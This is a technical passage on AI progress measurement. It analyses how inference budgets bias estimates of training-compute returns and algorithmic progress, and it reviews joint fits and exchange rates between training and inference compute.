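In the first invented case, δ was 1.5. Suppose that 0.5 of this came from training that made longer reasoning worthwhile and 1.0 from cheaper chips. The effect at fixed budget is 10, the total effect is 12.5, and the uncorrected slope is 17.5. The uncorrected slope equals the total effect only if training caused all the growth in budgets.

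The best budget on a log-linear curve gives a way to split δ. That budget was v·g/(2.3·c), where v is the value of a point and c the price per token. In logarithms,

log10(I*) = log10(g) + log10(v) − log10(c) + constant

If training doubles g, twice as many tokens are worth buying, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. A tenfold price cut adds one order of magnitude, even if the model doesn't change. With measured slopes and a price history, an analyst could estimate how much of the growth in budgets was due to training. The estimate assumes that users and testers choose budgets roughly in line with cost and value, which is doubtful for benchmark runs, where testers often choose the highest setting.

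If training raises g, the effect at fixed budget also depends on the budget chosen. Suppose two models score the same at 100,000 tokens, but reinforcement learning has given the newer one a g of 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, compared with 5 for the older one. The benefit of the training is then zero at 100,000 tokens and 10 points at 10 million. Analysts should therefore state the budget when they report the effect.

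The effect also depends on whether the inference budget is measured in tokens or FLOP, since a larger model uses more FLOP per token. If b is the effect at a fixed number of tokens, and the number of active parameters rises by ν orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute, the effect at fixed inference FLOP is b − g·ν. If developers scale parameters and training data equally, ν is 0.5, and the effect in the invented case is 7.5 points instead of 10.

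The total effect suits predictions of how good the best available system will be if developers train larger models and users let them reason for as long as is worthwhile. It also includes the gains a developer makes by teaching a model to use long reasoning well. The effect at fixed budget is more relevant to users whose spending per task can't grow, and to a lab that has to divide a fixed stock of chips among many copies of a model. It also allows a fair comparison of two training methods at equal running cost.

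Adding the published budget to the regression doesn't reliably give the effect of training compute at a fixed budget. Developers with better methods may train models that reason longer and also score higher for other reasons. Among models with equal budgets, those with little training compute will then tend to have unusually good methods, which makes training compute look less useful than it is. The problem disappears if a tester sets the same series of budgets for every model, because the budget then doesn't depend on the developer.

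### The statistical model of the ECI

The ECI is a common choice for S in these fits. Epoch AI estimates it with a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams:

expected score of model m on benchmark j = σ(α_j·(θ_m − D_j))

σ is again the logistic function, θ_m is the model's capability (its ECI value), D_j is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_j sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI the slope is 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, the slope is 0.08 and the same rise takes about 35 points.

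Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a noise level for each benchmark, and publishes a 90% interval for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scores are the only data, and Epoch AI makes no assumptions about compute, release date or developer. Neither training compute nor inference compute is an input, so their effects can't be confused in the index, but a model's inference budget still affects its θ through its scores.

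Let γ be the number of ECI points that a tenfold larger budget is worth, with budgets measured relative to a common reference. If model m has a budget u_m orders of magnitude above the reference on every benchmark, the fit returns θ_m + γ·u_m as its capability. If the testers of benchmark j give every model w_j orders of magnitude more than the reference, the fit returns D_j − γ·w_j as the benchmark's difficulty, which makes it look easier than it is. In both cases the predicted scores are the same as in a fit that includes a budget term. A good fit to the scores therefore can't show that budgets were equal, and the published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

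Inference budgets also affect the ECI scale itself. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only GPT-5 is a reasoning model. The 20 points between them include whatever GPT-5 gained from its longer reasoning, so the size of an ECI point depends on the inference budget GPT-5 had when it was tested.

An analyst can derive γ from ordinary score curves. Near a score of 50%, one ECI point adds α_j/4 to the expected score, which is 5.25 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. A larger budget that adds 10 percentage points is therefore worth about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. The effect on the whole index depends on how many of the model's other scores also rise.

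### The efficiency estimates in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks"

Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress in three ways that differ in how they get b, the return to training compute. In their preferred method, they first estimated b within three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). They then subtracted b·log10(C) from each leading model's capability and measured how fast the remainder grew.

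Ignoring inference budgets probably causes almost no error in the first step, because the LLaMA models answer without long reasoning and models in one family probably used similar numbers of tokens. In the second step, the remainder contains everything except training compute, so any growth in inference budgets among leading models is counted as algorithmic progress, as in the invented case with constant training compute.

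The table converts their results to the notation used here. Capability is on their scale, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. The values of b in the last row follow from the published rate.

| How they estimated b | b (units per tenfold increase in C) | d (units a year) | Annual factor | Where growth in budgets goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within LLaMA families | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6 | Algorithmic progress |
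| Across all models with known training compute | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7 | Partly training compute, partly algorithmic progress |
| Ordinary regression on training compute and date | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20 | Depends on whether budgets follow training compute or date |

Ho and colleagues warn that the slope across all models is too high, because newer models have both more training compute and better methods. Larger inference budgets in newer models would add to this error. But budgets don't explain all the differences in the table. The three LLaMA families alone give annual factors of 5, 4 and 20, and all three estimates use the same leading models, so the budgets of those models can't be the reason the factors differ.

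If budget growth contributed a third of the 0.30 units a year, the preferred estimate would fall from a factor of about 6 to a little over 3. The published data are not enough to tell whether a third is too high or too low. Ho and colleagues tested how their capability scores changed with different benchmarks, reference points and periods. They say their robustness checks also account for the evaluation setup, but they report no test that varies the inference budget.

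Missing figures for training compute add to the uncertainty. The calculation can include only models with a compute estimate, and developers of leading models rarely publish one. Ho and colleagues also exclude distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because the compute of the final training run doesn't account for the larger model's contribution. But it isn't always public which models are distilled.

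Ho and colleagues use GPT-5 and Grok 4 to warn against inferring a trend from a single pair of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The comparison also omits the inference compute that each model used for its scores.

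### Estimates of catch-up progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which it calls catch-up progress. The study is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had. It then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

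*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. The median across scores is a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60. Overall, the author expects a factor of 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The full version reports a factor of about 30,000 a year for a score of 45, based on six models over less than seven months. For most other scores, the factor was between 5 and 70.

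The calculation holds the score constant and lets training compute vary. If inference budgets grow over time, the equation for S gives an annual fall in the training compute needed, in orders of magnitude, of

d/b + (g/b)·(annual growth in log10 I)

If g/b is one half, a tenfold annual increase in budgets would add half an order of magnitude per year, or a factor of about 3, to the measured rate.

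Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the index with reasoning, and a reader of the post gives its score without reasoning as 41. Its training compute is the same in both cases, but it reaches the 45-point level only with reasoning. The main calculation excludes this model because it uses only training compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

This filter removes many proprietary models, and it is unclear which way that skews the result. The author points out that o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly took less training compute. Including it would lower the starting point and make the decline less steep. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, would usually expect such gaps to make progress look too slow. When the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which Shah suspected were driving the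 result, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

Shah also thought the estimate too high as a measure of catch-up progress, partly because later models are more likely to have reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning might be ordinary algorithmic progress, like the earlier switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, but conceded that inference compute may be substituting for training compute. Shah answered that catch-up progress is meant to track the cost of getting a given benefit, and that training compute stopped being a good proxy for that cost with reasoning models.

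Which view is right depends on the use. If the worry is that a small group could train a model that can do one catastrophic thing, the fall in training compute is the relevant number and the cost of inference hardly matters. Shah accepts this for tasks that are cheap to run. He argues that running costs do matter for ordinary economic work, where a model that needs a tenth of the training compute but a hundred times the tokens may not have caught up.

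### Other regressions on training compute

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their 2026 regression, so their slope is close to the effect of training compute at a small, fixed inference budget. It does not estimate the total effect of training a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the older estimates and finds that none fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. If C leaves out reinforcement learning, the regression omits two variables that arrived together, the extra training and the longer answers it made useful. The date term absorbs most of both effects. The review's best guess, with post-training included, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

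The review cites as evidence gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute. Comparing it with the trend for OpenAI's non-reasoning models implies progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so part of its lead may come from its inference budget. If so, the factor estimates total progress, including gains from longer answers, and is an upper bound on progress at a fixed budget.

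The formula b + g·δ also applies to any other missing variable that raises scores. Parker Whitfill made a similar criticism of an earlier study, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. He argues that the labs that train the largest models may also have the best methods, in which case the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate. If the errors from different missing variables run in opposite directions, correcting for inference budgets alone could move an estimate further from the truth.

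### The data needed to interpret Epoch AI's frontier rates

Since September 2024, the highest ECI value has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier non-reasoning models. In the notation of this section, each rate is

b·(annual growth in log10 C) + d + g·(annual growth in log10 I)

with b, d and g now in ECI points. The ECI data supply only the total. To find out how much of the 8-point difference comes from growing budgets, an analyst needs g and the growth in budgets in each period. If budgets were constant in the earlier period, this is how fast they would have had to grow later to account for all 8 points:

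| g (ECI points per tenfold increase in budget) | Budget growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000-fold |
| 4 | 100-fold |
| 8 | 10-fold |

Estimating the distortion requires the tokens or FLOP per task behind each score for all 23 models on the two frontiers. It also requires curves of score against inference budget for several of these models, on the benchmarks that carry the most weight in the index. Training compute, including reinforcement learning, is needed too, because its growth may also have differed between the periods.

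The published table gives partial evidence of the size of the distortion. Five of the 13 reasoning models on the frontier are OpenAI's Pro versions, which spend more compute on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2 Pro 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.2. Refitting the frontier without the Pro versions gives about 13 points a year instead of 14. The ordinary versions may also have used more tokens with each generation, and this refit does not correct for that.

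Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on 25 July 2025. The Thinking version has an ECI of 144.8 and the Instruct version 139.0. They are the same size and their training compute is probably similar, so a fit on training compute would leave most of the 5.8-point gap unexplained. But the two versions also had different post-training, so isolating the effect of longer answers would require running the Thinking version with a budget as small as the Instruct version uses.

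The timing of the acceleration doesn't isolate the effect of inference budgets either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that larger inference budgets, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other. It found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, which allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Those tight limits on inference could explain the exception, but so could the fact that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. With only about a year of earlier data, the test could also have missed an acceleration.

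## Fitting training compute and inference budget together

So far, the value of g in the bias formula has come from outside the fit. An analyst who has each model's scores at several inference budgets can estimate b and g together, and can also check whether models with more training compute make better use of extra tokens.

### The terms of the model

Each row of the dataset is one model at one budget, and the fit is

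ln(S/(1 − S)) = a + b·x + g·z + q·x·z + d·t

S is now a share between 0 and 1, and t is still the release date. x is the number of orders of magnitude by which training compute exceeds a reference value, say 10²⁴ FLOP. z measures the inference budget in the same way, relative to, say, 10,000 tokens. Because the fit includes the product x·z, the reference values determine what b and g mean. With these values, b is the return to training compute at a budget of 10,000 tokens, and g is the return to budget for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Without them, b would be the return to training compute at a budget of one token, which nobody tests.

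The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, as in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, so predictions stay between 0% and 100%. If g is 0.5, a tenfold larger budget raises a 50% score to 62% but a 90% score only to 94%. Real curves may have narrower limits, because guessing sets a floor on multiple-choice tests and some tasks may be unsolvable at any budget. The analyst can then replace S with (S − f)/(u − f), where f is the floor and u is the score at the plateau.

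The term g·z can't represent a score that falls as the budget grows. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) made models reason for at least a set number of tokens. For every model and dataset it tested, accuracy rose over one part of the range and fell over another. The fit should therefore use only the rising part of each curve.

The interaction term, q·x·z, lets the two kinds of compute reinforce each other. The return to training compute is b + q·z, and the return to budget is g + q·x. If q is positive, a model with more training compute gains more from the same increase in tokens, and extra training compute helps users more if they have large budgets.

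Whether training compute and inference budget interact depends on the scale used to measure performance. With g = 0.5 and q = 0, the fit has no interaction, but a tenfold larger budget adds 12 points to a model at 50% and only 5.5 points to a model at 10%.

The average number of tokens a model used at each setting is usually a better value for z than the number the tester requested. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the length of the reasoning. If the model answers the same questions at every setting, differences in question difficulty cancel out when the settings are compared.

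Testing each model at more budgets makes the estimate of g more precise but improves the estimate of b only slightly. Ten models at six budgets give 60 rows but only ten values of training compute. The standard errors should therefore be computed with the model, not the row, as the independent observation.

### The exchange rate

Two combinations of training compute and budget give the same score when the right-hand side of the equation is the same. For models of the same date and with no interaction, this means

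b·Δx + g·Δz = 0

A model with one order of magnitude less training compute therefore needs b/g orders of magnitude more inference budget, and this ratio is the exchange rate. If b is 0.8, close to the estimate by Mertens and colleagues, and g is 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6, so a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 40 times as many tokens.

With an interaction, the rate for a small step is (b + q·z)/(g + q·x), so it depends on the values of x and z at the start of the step. The table compares models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, using the same b and g and setting q = 0.2. Of these three values, only b has any basis in data.

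| Larger model's budget (tokens) | Gain in log-odds from tenfold training compute | Budget at which the smaller model matches it | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 400,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 10 million | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 250 million | 2.4 |

An equal-score curve joins all combinations of training compute and inference budget that give the same score. If the two don't interact in the fit, these curves are parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes. Plateaus bend them into an L shape, because past a certain point extra tokens cannot make up for less training.

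One test for an interaction gives the same result in points and log-odds. If q is zero, the smaller model's score curve is the larger model's curve moved to the right by the same distance at every height. The same test works for two models that differ in training method. In the AIME results of Zhou and colleagues, R1-32B and s1-32B have the same size and ran at the same budgets. By interpolation, s1-32B needs 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens as R1-32B to reach any score from 33% to 47%, and the ratio shows no clear trend over that range. Above about 48%, s1-32B doesn't match R1-32B at any tested budget.

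A regression on all the budgets would still show an interaction, because the gap between the two models grows from 0.17 in log-odds at 500 tokens to 0.37 at 16,000. Most of that growth occurs because s1-32B plateaus earlier, so the analyst should model the plateau before interpreting q. Neither result is firm, because there are only 60 problems.

Developers can use the exchange rate to divide their compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives that, if the exchange rate in FLOP is r, a developer needs the least total compute to reach a given performance when training uses r times as much as all inference over the model's life. If r is 2 and the developer uses equal amounts for both, it could raise training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, cut inference compute by 0.2 and use 5.5% less in total with no loss of performance.

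### Evidence from before reasoning models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made the first clear measurement by training about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect their sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, in which a network learns from games against itself and searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. The size of that search is the inference budget. Jones always trained with a search of 64 positions, then tested saved copies of the networks with searches of 1 to 512.

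Jones measured strength in Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. Elo is already a log-odds scale, so it needs no link function. In the range where strength was rising, tenfold more training compute added about 500 points. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, an exchange rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of search per order of magnitude of training. The trade ended when search was down to one position, the smallest possible.

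Jones had expected inference compute to be a much weaker substitute for training compute. His explanation is that search has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position that could arise.

Jones's design is close to ideal for this purpose, because the tester set the budgets and every network was trained by the same method. It is less clear whether the result applies elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding supports only the b term.

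Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the Hex experiment and fitted

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where M is the size of the search and σ₁ and σ₂ are separate S-shaped curves. For their shape, they used a formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which had also fitted Jones's search results. The model has no interaction, but the exchange rate still changes, because it is the ratio of the slopes of two curves that flatten at different points. For weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude of search replaced one of training. For strong players, 1.1 replaced 1.6, a rate of about 0.7. At perfect play the trade disappeared.

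The fit for the programming system AlphaCode includes an interaction between training compute and inference budget. The slope of the score curve is g + q·x, so it rises linearly with x, the logarithm of training compute. If the system could submit every solution it generated, up to 4 orders of magnitude of training could be traded for 6 of inference. With only ten submissions, the limit was about 1 order of magnitude of training for 1.45 of inference. The researchers put little weight on the larger figures, which extrapolate over twice the range of the data.

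They also studied other techniques, and from all of them they drew rules of thumb for models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Training compute saved (orders of magnitude) | Extra inference compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 1 | 1–2 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | about 2 | 2–3 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 3–4 | 5–6 |

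The exchange rate is between 1 and 2 in every row, but the trade extends further in some rows than in others. These ranges start from a chat model that answers briefly, so a reasoning model at high effort has already used part of them. The rules are also partly a forecast, because Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data to fit a curve for chain-of-thought reasoning, which later became the most important technique.

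Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer with more compute should train a larger model or run a small one for longer. They compared a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, on mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The larger model gave a single answer, while the small one could revise its answers or search among several, using a model that scores solutions.

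They set the total compute equal on both sides. Multiplying the parameters by M, with the same training data, multiplies both training and inference compute by M. If R is the number of tokens generated over the model's use divided by the number of pretraining tokens, the small model can therefore multiply its inference compute by

M + 3·(M − 1)/R

For M = 14, that is a factor of 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79 and 16 when R is 22. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when R was low, while the larger one did better on hard questions or when R was high.

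One exchange rate can't cover a whole benchmark. Extra inference helped little on the hard questions, so g was close to zero and b/g was very large. The results for different values of R show that a fixed amount of compute allows less extra inference per question when a model has to answer many questions. They don't show a change in the exchange rate.

### Joint fits for language models since 2025

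The best-identified joint law for language models so far may be the one from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They used 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and drew k answers per question. Their first version fits

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where L is the average of −log(probability that at least one of k answers is correct), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The first three terms are the standard formula for how a model's prediction error falls with size and data.

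The formula has no interaction term, but its exchange rate still changes with k. If a single term P·C^(−p) stands for the two training terms, the rate is

(p·P·C^(−p)) / (γ·G·k^(−γ))

The denominator shrinks as k grows, so a model that already draws many answers needs a larger increase in k to replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Even infinitely many answers would not change the training terms, which is why the curves are L-shaped.

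The second version predicts the success rate itself. It uses a logistic link for the average chance of success per answer and lets the spread of that chance across questions vary with training, so training and k do interact. Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions without the most heavily trained small models, then predicted those models' results. The simpler first version did better, at least on these tasks, with a relative error of 2.8% compared with 8.4% for the second.

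Their results also show that C and inference FLOP together don't determine the score. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they compared two models with equal training compute and inference compute per question. The model with 455 million parameters and the usual ratio of data to parameters scored 27.3%. The model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 12 times as much text, scored 49.9% because it could generate about 27 answers per question instead of two with the same inference compute. A joint fit therefore needs either a term for model size or models with similar ratios of data to parameters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise treats parameters, training data and inference tokens as separate quantities to allocate.

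In the LAMBADA figures, a question counts as solved if any answer is correct, and none of the models reasons at length, so the fitted constants don't apply to current models. The value of g depends on the whole system, including how it uses extra answers, and not only on the model's weights. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems when it used extra inference compute well. The best way to use that compute depended on the model, the second model that scored its steps, and the difficulty of the problem.

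*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) measures how ability varies with thinking level in current reasoning models. Its benchmark has 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning over everyday knowledge. The paper treats each model at each thinking level as a separate test-taker, including 11 models in 35 configurations, and estimates each one's ability on a log-odds scale. In several model families, the highest thinking level scored 0.6 to 0.9 units above the lowest, at least as much as the gap between neighbouring leading families. The analysis has no term for training compute, but an analyst could use its ability estimates as the dependent variable in a joint model.

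A joint fit would require a close look at how the benchmark handles failed runs. Patel and colleagues count empty or truncated answers as missing because many come from technical failures at high thinking levels. This is sensible for measuring ability, but an answer that is incomplete because the model ran out of budget should count as a failure. Otherwise, the fit will overstate scores at small budgets.

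### Equal-score curves from public leaderboard data

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) comes closest to measuring the exchange rate for recent models. The analysis, from a fellowship at MIRI, is about whether inference compute could undermine rules that limit training compute, such as MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The exchange rate determines how much capability a developer below the limit could recover by running its model for longer.

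Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla sorted runs into training-compute bands half an order of magnitude wide and into eight bands by number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla then averaged the ten highest scores in each combination of bands and drew one curve through the averages for each training-compute band. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and the curves flattened as tokens increased.

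The analysis derives an exchange rate between training compute and inference tokens from the points where the curves reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The post reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, both here and in its conclusions. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A gap of 1.4 would require 2.8 million tokens for the models trained with less compute, so rounding doesn't explain the difference. The published token counts give an exchange rate of about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference tokens per order of magnitude of training compute.

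Even this figure has a wide margin of error, because the training bands are broad. If the two bands start one order of magnitude apart, as their labels suggest, the models in them could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The exchange rate could then be between 0.8 and 2.3.

The token counts are totals for the whole benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each question was asked once, the models with more training compute used about 560 tokens per question and the others used about 8,100. If Artificial Analysis repeated the test, the numbers per question are lower. An answer of 560 tokens is typical of a chat model, so the comparison is probably between large chat models and smaller reasoning models. In that case, the gap reflects different training methods as well as different budgets, and it doesn't show how far a single model could move along its own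 curve.

Converting tokens into compute makes the gap smaller, because the smaller model's extra tokens are cheaper. With ν again for the growth in active parameters per order of magnitude of training compute,

exchange rate in FLOP = exchange rate in tokens − ν

If developers scale parameters and data equally, ν is 0.5 and the rate falls from 1.16 to 0.66. The smaller models would need 14 times the tokens but only 4.5 times the compute. Ruiloba Portilla describes the result as in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, but 0.66 is below their range of 1 to 2, which is also in FLOP.

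Analysts can properly convert tokens to FLOP only for open models. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) estimated FLOP per question for 19 of them, including the compute used by attention. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gave the best accuracy for a given amount of compute because they can reason at length with less compute per token. This advantage would not show up in a plot of accuracy against tokens.

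### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Ruiloba Portilla also compares OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. This comparison is better evidence because the same developer released both models on the same day and each has several effort settings. The larger model took 9 times the training compute. It has 117 billion parameters, compared with 21 billion, but uses only 5.1 billion per token, compared with 3.6 billion. ν is therefore about 0.16 for this pair, so a token ratio is a reasonable guide to a compute ratio.

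Two model sizes and two effort settings give four scores per benchmark, enough to calculate the return to training compute at each effort setting and the return to inference budget for each model. The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as many points per tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents with tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks.

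This suggests that q is positive for some tasks and negative for others, but the slopes are in points rather than log-odds, so part of the difference may come from the scale. A ratio of slopes also becomes very large when the smaller model gains almost nothing, which can happen by chance. Four scores determine a, b, g and q exactly, so no data are left to check the fit.

The post's own slopes are evidence against its conclusion that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. If the smaller model gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks, it needs far more of them to catch up, and may never do so. This agrees with what Snell and colleagues found on hard mathematics questions.

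Ruiloba Portilla also fitted a line through the band averages for each half-year of releases and found no consistent trend in the slopes. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding that newer models gain more from larger budgets, because AISI compared each model with itself at different budgets, while these lines compare different models at different budgets.

### What makes these fits unreliable

The average score of the top models at a given combination of training compute and inference budget depends on how many runs that combination has. If it has ten runs, the average of the top ten is the average of all of them. If it has 40 and scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of the top ten is about 12 points higher, even if the models are no better. Combinations with many runs will therefore look stronger than those with few. A regression on all the runs avoids this.

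Budgets that developers or models choose can bias g in either direction. Developers may offer high effort settings mainly for models that benefit from them, which makes extra tokens look more useful than they are. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, so a weak model may write longer answers because it fails more often, which makes extra tokens look less useful.

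Release date causes trouble whether or not the fit includes it. The equal-score curves have no date term. If the smaller models are newer by Δt years, better methods make up for part of their missing training compute, and the apparent exchange rate is

b/g − (d/g)·Δt

With b = 0.8, g = 0.5 and d = 0.4 a year, a one-year difference halves the rate from 1.6 to 0.8. Adding a date term removes this error, but it can't help much if budgets and dates rise together. If training compute and date already predict 90% of the variation in budgets, the standard error of g is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if budgets were unrelated to either. Developers who split their compute between training and inference according to Epoch AI's rule make this worse, because their training compute and total inference grow together.

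Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the main limitation. The problem is worst for closed models, whose training compute mostly has to be estimated from outside. Random errors in these estimates flatten the fitted slope. If true training compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a simple regression gives only about 74% of the true b. The exchange rate is then too low by the same proportion.

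### Data that would separate the terms

The most useful data would come from open model families with several sizes and a common training recipe, run at budgets the tester sets. Three sizes, two generations and five budgets would give 30 scores from six models. Differences between sizes within a generation identify b, and differences between budgets for one model identify g. Comparing the score curves of different sizes identifies q, and comparing generations at equal training compute identifies d. A third generation would help show whether g changes over time.

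The models of different sizes should have similar ratios of data to parameters, or the fit needs a separate term for size. Each model should also have had its own reinforcement learning, which rules out distilled models. At least four of the inference budgets should lie below the plateau, and the tester should record FLOP as well as tokens.

Existing material covers parts of this. Patel and colleagues have published 615 of their problems with fitted difficulties, so a tester could place an open model family on the same scale by running every model at the same inference budgets, though models trained after the release may have seen the problems. The gpt-oss models have known sizes and adjustable reasoning effort, but comparing two sizes from one generation can't separate the effect of training compute from the effects of their other differences.

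Closed models can still contribute if the analyst fits in two steps. The first step gives every model its own level and slope,

ln(S/(1 − S)) = μ_m + g_m·z

and needs no figures for training compute. The second step regresses the levels μ_m and the slopes g_m on training compute and date, using only models with reliable estimates. AISI's curves, for example, could enter the first step as they are. They would improve the estimate of how slopes vary between models, while b would still depend on the few models whose training compute is known.

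## Separating gains from longer thinking and gains from better models

A joint fit gives average returns over many models. Forecasters also want to know how much of a single release's gain over its predecessor comes from a better model and how much from longer thinking. An analyst who has the new model's scores across inference budgets and one result for the old model can split the gain by subtraction, but the split depends on whether the change of model or the longer thinking is counted first.

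### From the old score to the new one

Suppose the old model scores S_old with I₁ tokens per question, and the new model uses I₂ tokens. The gain is

S_new(I₂) − S_old(I₁) = [S_new(I₁) − S_old(I₁)] + [S_new(I₂) − S_new(I₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from the better model, measured as the vertical gap between the two curves at the old model's token count. The second is the gain from longer thinking, measured along the new model's curve. If the old model scores 40 with 1,000 tokens, and the new one scores 45 with 1,000 and 65 with 10,000, then 5 of the 25 points gained come from the better model and 20 from longer thinking.

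S_new(I₁) is the difficult quantity to measure because a reasoning model rarely writes answers as short as a chat model's. The analyst usually has to extrapolate the reasoning model's curve to inference budgets below those in the data.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its presumed base model

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much reasoning had improved early reasoning models. They measured this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to multiply the older model's pretraining compute to match the reasoning model's score. They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute for one developer's models, found the compute at which it reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was presumably built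 from. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

For Anthropic, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can switch off the newer model's extended thinking, so Ho and Berg attributed the gain without it to training and the further gain from switching it on to inference. The total gain was about tenfold, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. The two steps contributed roughly equally, which makes each worth a factor of about 3.2 because the factors multiply.

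Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The step they credited to training therefore includes some longer thinking, and they acknowledge that this makes the split hard to interpret.

Ord reanalysed the same data in October 2025 to remove this overlap. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against output tokens on a logarithmic axis, fitted a straight line and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME contest.

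| Test | Total gain (points) | Gap at equal tokens | From longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
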